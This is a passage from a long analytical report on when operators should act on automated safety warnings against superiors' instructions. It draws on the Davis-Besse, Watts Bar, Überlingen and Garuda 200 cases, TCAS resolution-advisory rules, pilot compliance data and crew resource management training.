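| 1:41:08 | An operator presses the wrong buttons |
| 1:41:44 | The second auxiliary pump trips, leaving no source of feedwater |
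| About 1:44 | Workers leave the control room to restore pumps and valves by hand |
| 1:48:51 | Both steam generators now meet the procedure's definition of "dry" |
| 1:51:30 | A small startup pump begins to feed one steam generator |
| 1:53:22 | One auxiliary pump delivers significant flow |
| 1:54:46 | The other auxiliary pump does too |
| About 2:04 | The plant is essentially stable |

### A remedy that nobody wanted to use

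For a plant with no feedwater and two dry steam generators, the emergency procedure called for a method known as feed and bleed. The crew would lock open valves on the reactor's cooling system and let hot coolant escape while pumps forced cold water in. This cools the core without the steam generators, but it also spills radioactive coolant into the containment building, and the plant would have had to stay shut for days while workers cleaned up.

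The operator handling the feedwater recommended feed and bleed when the coolant leaving the reactor reached 591°F, about 40 degrees above normal after a shutdown. He suggested it twice while the shift supervisor was on the telephone with the operations superintendent. The superintendent told the supervisor to prepare for feed and bleed if an auxiliary pump was not cooling a steam generator within one minute. The supervisor held off because he expected the workers to restore the feedwater at any moment. He told investigators that feed and bleed was "a pretty drastic step" and he had not wanted to take it prematurely.

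He was therefore resisting a subordinate's advice, but not clearly disobeying a superior, who had told him only to prepare. He may also have had less time to act on the advice than this account suggests. The plant's records show one coolant loop at 588.6°F at 1:51:42 and at its peak of 593.5°F at 1:53:00. If the temperature rose steadily in between, it passed 591°F at about 1:52:20, nearly a minute after the startup pump began delivering water. This estimate is rough because the other loop may have been hotter.

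The NRC counted the failure to start feed and bleed as an operator error, because the procedure required it from 1:48:51, more than two and a half minutes before any feedwater returned. But it also found that nobody in the control room fully realized both steam generators were dry. The procedure defined "dry" as a pressure below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or a water level below 8 inches. The control room had no recorder to show whether the pressure was falling, and its level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so 8 inches was hard to read.

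The procedure told operators to track both trends on the safety parameter display system or by plotting the readings by hand. Both of the display system's channels were out of service, and the NRC did not require the plant to keep them working. Plotting by hand was impractical in an emergency. The supervisor said he had been waiting for the point at which the procedure required him to act, but that point had passed and he had no reliable way to know it.

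The shift technical advisor (STA), an independent adviser, might have noticed this, but he was asleep in a room half a mile from the plant, partway through a 24-hour shift, when the control room called him. Plant rules gave him ten minutes to get there. He arrived about 15 minutes after the reactor shut down, around the time the startup pump began running. Nobody asked for his technical advice. He looked up the emergency plan for the supervisor and later telephoned the NRC, but he had missed the start of the event and did not report that the steam generators had boiled nearly dry.

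### Was waiting a bad decision or a lucky one?

The feedwater came back, the core stayed covered and the plant avoided a long cleanup. To judge the decision fairly, we have to ask what would have happened if the repairs had taken longer and how much of this the supervisor could have known.

He had good reasons to wait a little. Workers were trying to restore three separate pumps. He had practiced feed and bleed on a simulator and was confident it would work. The operators and their managers also believed they had 30 minutes before they had to act to keep the core covered. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, estimated that if no one acted, the core would begin to be uncovered about 37 minutes after feedwater was lost. Its analysis assumed a reactor at full power, and the real event was somewhat milder.

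But in the analysis, action at 30 minutes succeeded only when the startup pump was also running. Without it, opening the relief valve and running both of the reactor's small makeup pumps would have delayed the uncovering of the core but not prevented it.

The stronger injection pumps could force water in only when the reactor's pressure was below about 1,830 pounds per square inch. Water at that pressure boils at 623°F, so once the coolant was hotter than that, the crew could not have lowered the pressure enough to use these pumps without boiling the coolant in the core. The NRC estimated that the coolant would have reached 623°F about 20 minutes after the loss of feedwater, or just after 2:00, so the remedy the supervisor was holding in reserve was becoming less effective as he waited.

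The repairs also went unusually well. Until January 1985, operators could start the startup pump with one switch in the control room. The plant had kept the pump isolated since then because of a concern about its pipes breaking, so starting it meant opening four valves and fitting fuses at several locations. The assistant shift supervisor did this in about four minutes, while operators who had walked through the job needed 15 to 20. At their pace, the pump would have started between about 2:02 and 2:07. The auxiliary pumps might still have come back first, but the workers sent to restart them had never done the job and struggled until a more experienced colleague arrived with a valve wrench.

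Suppose, using invented figures, that feed and bleed causes a loss of 1 unit, core damage causes a loss of 1,000, and there is an 80% chance that feedwater will return in the next few minutes. Waiting then avoids a loss of 0.8 units on average, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250, to the chance of core damage. If operators have about ten minutes left, waiting two or three minutes might meet that test, but waiting all ten almost certainly would not.

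The short wait therefore seems defensible, even though the procedure called for action. But nothing would reliably have ended it. The supervisor intended to act at a certain limit, but he had no display to show him when it was reached. If the repairs had taken longer, he might have kept waiting. A deadline, like the superintendent's one minute, would have worked without a display. The NRC expected operators at other plants to hesitate in the same way, and concluded that procedures for such drastic steps needed precise and clear instructions.

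Davis-Besse is good evidence that a person in command may put off an expensive protective step while cheaper options remain. It doesn't show whether a working display would have changed the decision. The man in command there said he would have started feed and bleed if it became necessary, so a clear message that both steam generators were dry might have been enough to persuade him. But he might also have doubted the message, since the display was so unreliable that the plant's operators did not depend on it.

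### Watts Bar saves six hours

On November 11, 2015, operators were restarting the first reactor at Watts Bar, a Tennessee nuclear plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, after a maintenance shutdown. Reactor coolant expands as it warms, so the crew has to drain some of it during startup, which is called letdown. Otherwise water fills the pressurizer and displaces the steam that controls the reactor's pressure.

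The normal letdown line was closed for a valve repair. The crew was using two other routes, one through the system that cools the reactor during shutdowns and one through a backup line called excess letdown. The next stage of the startup would close the first of these and leave only excess letdown, which carried too little water at the low pressures early in a startup.

The crew suspected this but did not know it for certain. According to investigators' summaries in the NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations* (2020), none of the crew thought it was a good idea to proceed without the normal line. None of them had ever heated up the reactor on excess letdown alone or trained to do so, and they did not know how much flow it would provide. The night crew had held off on the next stage because of the repair, and the shift manager also had doubts.

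The pressure came from the outage control center (OCC), the office that ran the maintenance schedule. According to the same summaries, the plant's operations director, who was working there, later said that "the whole OCC team was pushing to move forward". One employee saw the director tell the shift manager that he wanted the cooling-system route closed as soon as possible. The shift manager replied that he did not want to close it until the normal line was back. The director challenged him, and the shift manager gave in and ordered the crew to continue.

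With only excess letdown open, the pressurizer level rose from about 45% to 79% over the next 80 minutes. The crew tried to stop the rise by removing heat through the steam generators and reducing the water flowing in through the coolant pumps' seals, but neither worked. They then reopened the cooling-system route, which brought the level under control before it reached the high-level alarm. At the average rate, the pressurizer would have filled in about another 50 minutes.

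In an email that afternoon about the residual heat removal (RHR) cooling system, the shift manager told other senior operators to "never let anyone talk you into removing RHR from service" without normal letdown. The operations director later conceded that the plan was "not the safest path" and that he had not seen it done in 15 shutdowns. Waiting for the repair would have taken at most six hours.

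As at Davis-Besse, the crew regained control in time, but here the decision is hard to excuse even in hindsight. The best argument for going ahead is that the crew could reopen the closed route if the level rose, as they eventually did. But they had no approved procedure for responding to such a rise, and everyone involved was guessing about the flow. Finding out was worth a six-hour delay.

### Who had to prove what

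Under TVA's written procedure, operators were supposed to stop when unsure. But according to the NRC's final decision, *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2020), numerous operators said senior managers expected them to show that a scheduled operation was unsafe or prohibited by plant procedures before stopping or delaying it.

Under the written rule, not knowing whether excess letdown would work was a reason to stop, but the managers' rule called for carrying on because the crew had no proof. The operator in the pump example would be in the same position, because a warning with an 8.7% chance of being true can justify stopping the pump but cannot prove that the seal is failing. TVA argued that the written rule was only an aspiration and that the NRC could not enforce it. The NRC disagreed and cited a violation.

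"When in doubt, wait" would have been good advice at Watts Bar, where waiting was the cautious choice and pressure to produce favored acting. It would have been dangerous at Davis-Besse, where waiting protected production but used up the safety margin. The pump example resembles Davis-Besse, because waiting until seven means leaving the equipment running while its condition may be getting worse.

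The source of the pressure also differed. At Davis-Besse, the supervisor made his own decision against advice from people in the room, and the manager on the telephone leaned toward caution. At Watts Bar, the shift manager had the formal authority and agreed with his crew, but then yielded to people outside the room. This suggests that giving the decision to a licensed operator on the spot is not enough if managers can keep pressing until that operator gives in. It does not show whether an automated warning would have helped the shift manager resist. A calculation of the letdown flow, displayed on a screen, might have given him the proof he needed, or the outage center might have dismissed it along with the crew's doubts.

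### An event that nearly left no record

The crew did not record the uncontrolled rise, or what they did to stop it, in the operating log. Staff entered the event in the plant's problem-reporting system only after the NRC started asking questions in December.

The shift manager then gave investigators an inaccurate account. On December 18 he said that the crew had not pushed back significantly and that nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision. But in one email he wrote that others had talked him into proceeding, and in another that the decision was really senior management's and he had not told the NRC so. He also suggested that he feared retaliation, although a few weeks later he spoke openly in an internal TVA review about management's role.

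Other allegations concern his superiors. In March 2020 the NRC listed 12 apparent violations, which are preliminary allegations that a company can contest before the agency decides. In one, employees told an inspector that the crew had opened the valves to allow the letdown repair, although that repair had started hours earlier. In another, the draft of an internal review blamed both the control room and the outage center, but the final version blamed only the control room. The changes came after a conference call between the review's leader, the site vice president and the plant manager.

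The NRC's final findings were narrower. In November 2020 it cited five violations and proposed penalties totaling $903,471. In July 2021 its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* reduced these to three violations and a proposed penalty of $303,471.

| Conduct | November 2020 | July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeding with the startup despite uncertainty | Violation, no penalty | Violation, no penalty |
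| Leaving the event out of the logs | Violation, penalty of $300,000 shared with the row below | Violation, no penalty |
| Restoring letdown without first starting a pump, as the procedure required | Violation, penalty shared with the row above | Not cited |
| Shift manager's inaccurate account to investigators | Violation, $303,471 | Violation, $303,471 |
| Changing a startup procedure two days earlier without full review | Violation, $300,000 | Not cited |
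| Seven other apparent violations | Not cited | Not cited |

The allegations about the inspector's question and the edited review are among the seven in the last row, so they should not be read as established violations. However, the NRC did conclude in its November letter that TVA's senior management and staff "failed to communicate with candor, clarity, and integrity" in several dealings with the agency. It also attributed the plant's weak decision-making directly to the site vice president and plant manager at the time. On the same day, it issued violations to two managers and a plant operator (NRC, 2020).

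The decision to continue carried no fine in either version. The only penalty left in 2021 was for what the shift manager said about it afterward. The NRC depends on truthful accounts, so it has reason to punish false ones heavily. But a manager deciding whether to push a crew would learn little from the size of the fine about the consequences of doing so.

The accident record tends to make orders to continue look worse than they are, but Watts Bar suggests that missing records create the opposite bias. When a crew gives in to pressure and then corrects the problem, the people involved have reasons not to write it down, so such cases may be more common than the published record suggests.

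### A chilled work environment

On March 23, 2016, the NRC sent TVA a letter concluding that the Watts Bar operations department had a chilled work environment, meaning that employees perceived their employer as suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. Operators did not feel free to raise concerns through every available channel, because they feared retaliation. The NRC reported no serious safety violations at that point, but warned that influence from outside the control room had affected how operators ran the plant. In *TVA/Wetzel*, Kabat (2019), a lawyer, sent the letter to a federal investigator as an exhibit in a later employment complaint.

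An NRC team returned in September to check for improvement. It spoke with 136 employees in interviews and in focus groups whose members were chosen at random from eight departments. Licensed operators reported slight improvements and said they felt free to do their jobs without undue outside pressure. But across the site, nearly half of those interviewed thought raising a concern could lead to retaliation, although most said they would raise a nuclear safety concern themselves.

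Part of the explanation is that employees defined "nuclear safety" narrowly. Many would not raise problems they considered unrelated to it, such as faulty procedures and long-standing equipment faults, even though these can affect nuclear safety. Most said they had the authority to stop work, but many believed managers would think less of them for using it to delay a job on which the schedule depended. Some said managers offered the work to other employees or contractors who were less likely to object.

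TVA had its own panel to watch for such problems. In November 2015, the month of the troubled startup, the panel rated the plant's environment for raising concerns as a strength. The panel later rated the environment acceptable, partly because surveys found that a high percentage of staff were willing to speak up. The inspectors pointed out that this finding did not show whether employees expected retaliation or thought anyone would fix the problem. The survey question also would not have picked up what went wrong on November 11, when the startup went ahead even though the crew had told the shift manager about their doubts and he had objected to the operations director.

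## What changed when pilots were told to obey the warning over the controller?

On July 1, 2002, above the German town of Überlingen, an airline crew heard an air traffic controller order them to descend and, seconds later, an automated voice instruct them to climb. They kept descending and hit a cargo aircraft, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Aviation rules now require pilots to follow the automated warning when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The case is close to the pump example because pilots must normally obey controllers, although controllers do not manage pilots and cannot discipline them. It differs from Watts Bar, where no instrument contradicted the order to carry on.

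### How the computers choose opposite maneuvers

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers and their radar. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate where each aircraft is, and once a second it updates the time left until that aircraft will be closest.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the sequence of TCAS warnings. Above 20,000 feet, a voice calls "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other. During this traffic advisory, pilots should look for the other aircraft but not maneuver yet. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are still on course to pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "climb, climb". RAs call only for vertical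 maneuvers.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers exchange data through the transponders so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The instructions are designed for each crew to start within five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If the aircraft are not separating fast enough, TCAS can raise the required rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

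Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude when the RAs sound, 35 seconds before they would meet. Each crew takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach the required rate, which leaves 27 seconds at 25 feet per second. Each aircraft moves about 710 feet vertically, so they pass roughly 1,420 feet apart. If one crew ignores its RA and stays level, the gap is 710 feet, still enough to avoid a collision. But if that crew climbs or descends against its RA at the same rate, the gap is zero, even though the other crew followed its own RA correctly.

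### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

Both aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. One was a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a DHL Boeing 757 with only its two pilots on board.

The Tupolev had five people in the cockpit. A captain was flying under the supervision of an instructor, the airline's chief pilot, whom the BFU considered in command. A copilot with no official duties on the flight sat behind them. The crew had seen the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and had been discussing it.

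| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory, while the copilot is away from his seat |
| 43 | The controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic | |
| 36 | The RA "climb, climb" sounds as the pilot begins to descend | The RA "descend, descend" sounds |
| 34 | | The captain begins to descend |
| 33 | The copilot says "It says 'climb'", and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
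| 30 | The pilot pulls back on the controls and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes forward again | |
| 22 | | The RA changes to "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | The RA changes to "increase climb", and the copilot again says "It says 'climb'" | |
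| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller's order would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision and would have passed safely underneath. The RAs would also have worked if both crews had followed them, because the Boeing descended the same distance and the Tupolev would have been climbing. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed its RA.

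The controller did not know about the RAs, because no automatic link sent them to controllers at the time and he missed the Boeing crew's report. His repeated order was therefore no evidence that the warning was wrong, just as an order from a shift manager who has not seen the pump program's recommendation is no evidence against it. He also told the crew he was instructing that the traffic was at their "2 o'clock", ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was on their left.

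The crew may have come close to obeying the RA. The BFU thought the pilot might have pulled back at 30 seconds as a delayed reaction to the RA or to the copilot's remark. A second later the controller repeated the order, the instructor acknowledged it at once, and the descent steepened again. The copilot was right both times he spoke, but he only reported the RA and never told the others to climb.

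### Manuals that supported both choices

The Tupolev crew could have used their manual to justify following either the controller or TCAS. It described carrying out the controller's instructions correctly as the most important way to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited any maneuver contrary to an RA. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but also instructed pilots to follow an RA that conflicted with their clearance.

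International guidance was no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, wrote in one document that pilots must avoid maneuvers opposite to an RA, and in another that nothing in its TCAS procedures should stop pilots from using their best judgment. European regulators had clearly advised pilots to follow the RA in a 1998 training leaflet, but this was only guidance.

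Russia's right-of-way rule may have encouraged the crew to descend, as the controller had ordered. It required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same altitude to descend. The BFU lists this rule among the facts of the case, but nothing the crew said shows that they were thinking of it.

The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing pilots had practiced RAs in a simulator, the captain as recently as the week before. The Tupolev crew had passed a course but practiced in a parked aircraft, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. The airline said its pilots had never experienced a real TCAS event. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that each crew acted in line with the philosophy of its training.

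### One controller, two screens and no telephone

The controller in Zurich had noticed the conflict too late. A colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights, leaving him to cover two workstations about ten feet apart. A late arrival at a nearby airport kept drawing him to the second one. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that warns controllers of a conflict. The main telephone system was also off, and the backup did not work.

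Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an alert on their own system about two minutes before the collision. They tried to telephone the responsible controller in Zurich 11 times but never got through. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency radio frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with him first.

Johnson (2004) argues in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* that the BFU paid too little attention to how the Swiss had planned the maintenance. He also found that the Swiss had missed chances to learn from two earlier near-collisions with similar features. The precedence rule would not have fixed any of this, because it protects an aircraft after the ground system has failed.

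The same danger had already appeared in a near-collision in Japan in January 2001. A controller trying to separate two Japan Airlines jets told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its RA was to climb, but the captain could see the other jet, a DC-10, and kept descending. The DC-10's crew were also descending, following their own RA. The jets narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people on the 747 were injured as it dived.

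### What the rule requires

On October 1, 2002, three months after Überlingen, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow RAs even when a controller's instruction conflicts with them. In May 2004 it asked for further clarification. ICAO's procedures now contain the requirement, which the aviation safety website SKYbrary quotes in SKYbrary's *ACAS*. (ACAS is ICAO's general name for systems like TCAS.)

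The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European rule, requires pilots to respond immediately and follow the RA "even if there is a conflict" with an instruction from air traffic control. They must not maneuver in the opposite direction to the RA. They must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, change their flight path no more than necessary, and return to their clearance when the conflict is over.

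Pilots need not follow a resolution advisory (RA) if doing so would endanger the aircraft. The Tupolev manual, for example, ranked a ground proximity warning above an RA. Pilots may also switch RAs off when an emergency procedure calls for it or the aircraft cannot perform the maneuvers, for instance after an engine failure. The ban on maneuvering opposite to an RA has no stated exception, so a pilot with good reason not to follow an RA to climb still may not choose to descend.

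The rule has no exception for a pilot who can see the other aircraft, although German guidance and the Boeing operator's manual both had one in 2002. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency warned in *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013) that crews might still read some manuals as allowing them to disregard an RA because of what they could see. One reason to remove the exception, according to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, is that the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

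Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory (RA), the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others affected by the maneuver. The controller resumes that responsibility after the aircraft returns to its clearance or the crew accepts a new one. The rule therefore removes for pilots the kind of personal penalty that could deter the pump operator.

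*ACAS Bulletin 19* points out that the controller may not know about a resolution advisory (RA) until the pilot reports it. The controller can therefore still give a contrary order in the first few seconds, as happened at Überlingen. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of controllers and pilots suggest that the pilot reply "Unable, TCAS RA".

The rule gives only one kind of TCAS message, the resolution advisory, precedence over the controller, and for less than a minute at a time. A pilot may not depart from the controller's instructions because of a traffic advisory or because another aircraft appears on the display. *ACAS Bulletin 22* reports cases in which pilots ignored controllers for those reasons and maneuvered unnecessarily.

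### Do pilots follow it?

Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted about one RA for every 6,567 flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every eight years, so most of a pilot's experience with RAs has to come from training.

The same researchers, who work for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, later revised their analysis. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 initial resolution advisories (RAs) that lasted at least eight seconds. Of these, 144 only limited the aircraft's vertical speed, and the radar data did not include the limit, so they could assess only the other 1,032.

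Researchers used two methods to classify pilots' responses to a resolution advisory (RA). The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed 8 and 12 seconds after the RA. The adjusted method allowed pilots five seconds to react and accounted for the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed. It counted a response as opposite to the RA only if the vertical speed had changed in the wrong direction.

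| Response | Strict, 8 seconds | Strict, 12 seconds | Adjusted, 8 seconds | Adjusted, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Counted as too weak | Counted as too weak | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Under the strict method, about a third of pilots seem to have flown the wrong way, a trend the controllers' and pilots' federations called alarming. Under the adjusted method, almost none did. The difference comes mainly from "level off" RAs, which tell a crew to stop climbing or descending. They account for 315 of the 348 responses that the strict method classed as opposite at eight seconds.

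Aircraft in the study were typically climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet per minute when an RA sounded. If a pilot descending at that rate receives a level-off RA and responds as the designers assume, the pilot takes five seconds to react and then pulls up steadily at a quarter of the force of gravity. Eight seconds after the RA, the aircraft is still descending at about 650 feet per minute, and it takes more than nine seconds to level off. The strict method could therefore class a correct response as opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski think the method probably overcounts opposite responses, but they want recordings from the aircraft to confirm this.

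The improvement between 8 and 12 seconds under the strict method probably reflects the extra time. It also reflects a slightly different sample, because about 15% of the RAs had ended by then.

Compliance was still poor in the adjusted figures. Pilots followed only 85 (31%) of the 270 RAs to climb or descend, the type most like those at Überlingen, by the eight-second mark. Nine went the opposite way. Of the 38 aircraft flying level when one of these RAs sounded, 24 showed no detectable response. In the few close encounters with a descend RA, aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart when the pilot followed it (five cases) and 250 feet apart when the pilot did nothing (nine cases). They passed 69 feet apart in the one case where the pilot went the wrong way.

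These counts come from recordings made before October 2020, so compliance may have changed since.

### Why the radar data cannot show whom pilots obeyed

The radar recordings do not include what controllers said. A pilot who responded late may have been obeying a contrary order, looking for the other aircraft, or just surprised. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons and recommended separate research on them.

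In most cases the RA probably did not conflict with the controller's instruction. Level-off RAs made up 65% of the sample. They typically occur when the controller has correctly assigned two aircraft to levels 1,000 feet apart, but one is approaching its level so fast that TCAS predicts a collision. The pilot already intends to level off as instructed, and many in the industry believe that pilots often delay their response until they reach the assigned level. Pilots may think the RA is a false alarm, and they are often right that the other aircraft is safe.

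This could be a form of the cry-wolf effect, though nobody has tested whether unnecessary level-off RAs make pilots slower to respond to urgent ones. The federations advise pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before leveling off, which would reduce the number of unnecessary RAs.

Pilots still sometimes follow the controller over the warning, though a single case can't show how often. Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a case published by EUROCONTROL in which two air traffic control units had failed to coordinate. A Boeing 767 pilot disregarded a "descend" RA and climbed as the controller instructed, while the crew of an Airbus A319 followed their own RA to climb. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometer apart horizontally.

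In a 2017 survey cited by Michalski and Drozdowski, a significant number of pilots admitted that crews often do not follow RAs. A common explanation is that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft and decide for themselves. If this were the main reason, pilots should comply much better at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot. But above 29,000 feet, by the strict method, pilots had still responded too weakly to 10 of the 18 climb RAs that were active at 12 seconds, so seeing the other aircraft is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

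A simulator study could distinguish between the possible reasons by giving some crews an RA alone, others an RA with a contrary instruction from the controller, and others an RA with the other aircraft in plain view. If crews were slow even without a contrary instruction, surprise or lack of practice would be a better explanation than deference. Crews in a simulator expect trouble, though, so they would probably respond faster than crews on a routine flight.

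### Letting the autopilot do it

Some aircraft have an automatic version, which the federations call Auto-TCAS. When an RA sounds, the autopilot flies the maneuver, and the pilots monitor it and can take over. The federations advise crews with this equipment to leave the autopilot connected.

With the automatic version, a hesitant crew that does nothing complies with the RA, whereas with an ordinary RA it would be disobeying. This should mainly reduce late, weak and missing responses, the most common failures in the radar study. It should also reduce excessive responses, which can cause a new conflict with a third aircraft.

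A system that responds to resolution advisories through the autopilot might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's pilot was already following the controller's order, so he disconnected the part of the autopilot that controls climb and descent in the same second that the advisory sounded. The system could not have helped the crew after that unless its designers had allowed it to take back control. But that would make it automatic protection rather than an advisory system with a default, and a pilot facing a second danger, such as high ground, would be less able to refuse.

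Automatic execution also depends on the equipment being on and receiving correct data. In a two-week sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 on which TCAS was set to give only traffic advisories, probably by mistake in most cases. On another 1,715 it was off, broken or not installed. An altitude error could also send an aircraft the wrong way. The same error could mislead pilots obeying an ordinary RA, but they might notice something was wrong while starting the maneuver.

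On balance, the case for automatic execution looks strong where the rule already requires immediate obedience. If pilots are supposed to use their judgment only when the maneuver is dangerous, little is lost by having the autopilot start it. But this argument is based on the system's design, and a comparison of how crews with and without automatic execution respond to real RAs would be better evidence.

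### Where the rule fits

The rule works in the cockpit partly because there is no time for anything else. According to ICAO, RAs usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. That is too short for a crew to question a controller and get a useful answer, whereas the pump crew had four hours.

TCAS also has better information than the controller for avoiding an imminent collision. SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023) notes that TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than ground radar can. The controller knows more about the wider traffic, but that matters less in the last half minute. At a reactor, however, the shift manager may have better information than the program.

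Obeying a warning unnecessarily also usually causes little disruption, because the aircraft changes altitude briefly and then returns. Feed and bleed at Davis-Besse would have been far more disruptive, so a rule requiring it at every warning would need a much more reliable warning.

The strongest reason for the rule is coordination between aircraft. Each computer selects a maneuver that relies on the other crew obeying their own warning, so a pilot who departs from the warning can cause a collision even if his judgment is sound. A warning about a single pump involves no such coordination. Power grids may be closer to the aviation case, because operators in neighboring areas can undo each other's corrections, and a fixed rule might help for a few of those actions. A pipeline leak alarm is more like the pump warning, unless several stations have to close valves in a set order.

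A rule like aviation's is particularly unsuited to broad advice. It would have barred the crews at Beznau from overriding the computerized procedures, even when these wrongly called for faster cooling.

Some reactor dangers leave only seconds to respond, but designers have mostly assigned those to automatic protection. The warnings left for the crew tend to be slower and more ambiguous, and aviation's rule is least suitable for them.

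## Does training crews to challenge their leaders work?

When no fixed rule settles a conflict, the operator has to persuade the supervisor or act without his agreement. Airlines have trained crews for such disagreements since the early 1980s, in programs called crew resource management (CRM). Trainees like CRM and it seems to change how they behave, but nobody has shown how many accidents it prevents. Most of the research concerns a junior pilot who disagrees with a captain. In a few of the accidents, an automated warning supported the junior pilot's view, so these cases resemble the pump example.

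### The accidents that led to the training

Early airline captains worked largely alone, and their job rewarded independence. As aircraft became more complex, airlines added crew members, but each person still concentrated on their own tasks. Jet engines and better equipment made mechanical failures rarer, so by the 1970s crews caused most accidents.

*Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, singles out two of these accidents. An Eastern Air Lines aircraft crashed while a faulty landing gear indicator distracted its crew, and United Airlines flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978. In 1979 NASA held a conference on the problem. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006), NASA researchers had found that more than 60 US jet accidents between 1968 and 1976 involved failures such as poor decisions and poor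 leadership.

Many of the first courses borrowed their material from business schools and assessed each pilot's personality and leadership style. Pilots disliked these assessments and learned little from them about what to do differently. Over the next two decades, airlines shifted their focus to behavior that an instructor can see, such as whether a copilot speaks up during a simulated emergency. Instructors now assess these skills alongside flying skills.

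### What crews learn to do

In the briefing before a flight, the captain names the likely dangers, such as bad weather or an inexperienced colleague, and can invite the others to speak up. Crews learn to expect mistakes from everyone, including the captain, so pointing one out should carry less stigma. They also learn to announce an action, wait for a colleague to confirm it, and watch the result together, so a copilot can object to a wrong turn before the captain makes it.

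If the captain does not respond to an objection, the copilot should escalate. Airlines' schemes differ in detail, but typically the copilot asks a question, then states the concern, then proposes a specific action. At the reactor, the operator might ask what the shift manager makes of the seal readings, then say "I'm worried that the seal is failing", then "I recommend that we lower power and stop the pump now." Each step is harder to misunderstand than the one before and makes the disagreement more open.

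In the cockpit, the copilot's last step in challenging a captain is to take the controls. This step does not apply well to a reactor, where the operator already has the controls and would be disobeying an order.

### Garuda flight 200

On March 7, 2007, the captain of Garuda Indonesia flight 200, a Boeing 737, approached the runway at Yogyakarta too steeply and much too fast. The ground-proximity warning system, which warns crews when they are dangerously close to the ground or descending too quickly, gave 15 alerts and warnings. The copilot called twice for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away to try again. The captain landed anyway. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and several people died.

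In the Garuda 737 accident of 7 March 2007, the captain was intent on landing and either did not hear the warnings or did not heed them, according to a summary of the official Indonesian report in AeroSafety World (2008). Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-497 PK-GZC, Wednesday 7 March 2007* reproduces the report's list of causes. One is that the copilot did not follow company instructions to take control when he saw the captain repeatedly ignoring warnings to go around. Another is that Garuda had not trained its 737 crews in a simulator to respond to ground-proximity warnings.

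The copilot had therefore noticed the danger and proposed the right action. The last step failed, and it was the only one that could work without the captain's attention. If the captain had stopped hearing what the copilot said, a third call might have helped no more than the first two.

The missing simulator training probably affected both pilots. Practice might have given the captain a habit of climbing away when he heard "pull up". It might also have shown the copilot what a normal response looks like, so he would have recognized sooner that the captain wasn't going to make one.

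Taking control is also hard. The copilot had to decide that the captain would not change his mind, then take over a fast aircraft close to the ground while the captain was still flying it. If instructions tell a copilot to act when a captain "repeatedly" ignores warnings, he has to judge how many times is enough. A fixed number, such as two unanswered calls, would remove some of that judgment. The crews in the simulated feedwater emergency had a similar problem with a caution that let them act if conditions "degraded", and most waited for a numerical threshold.

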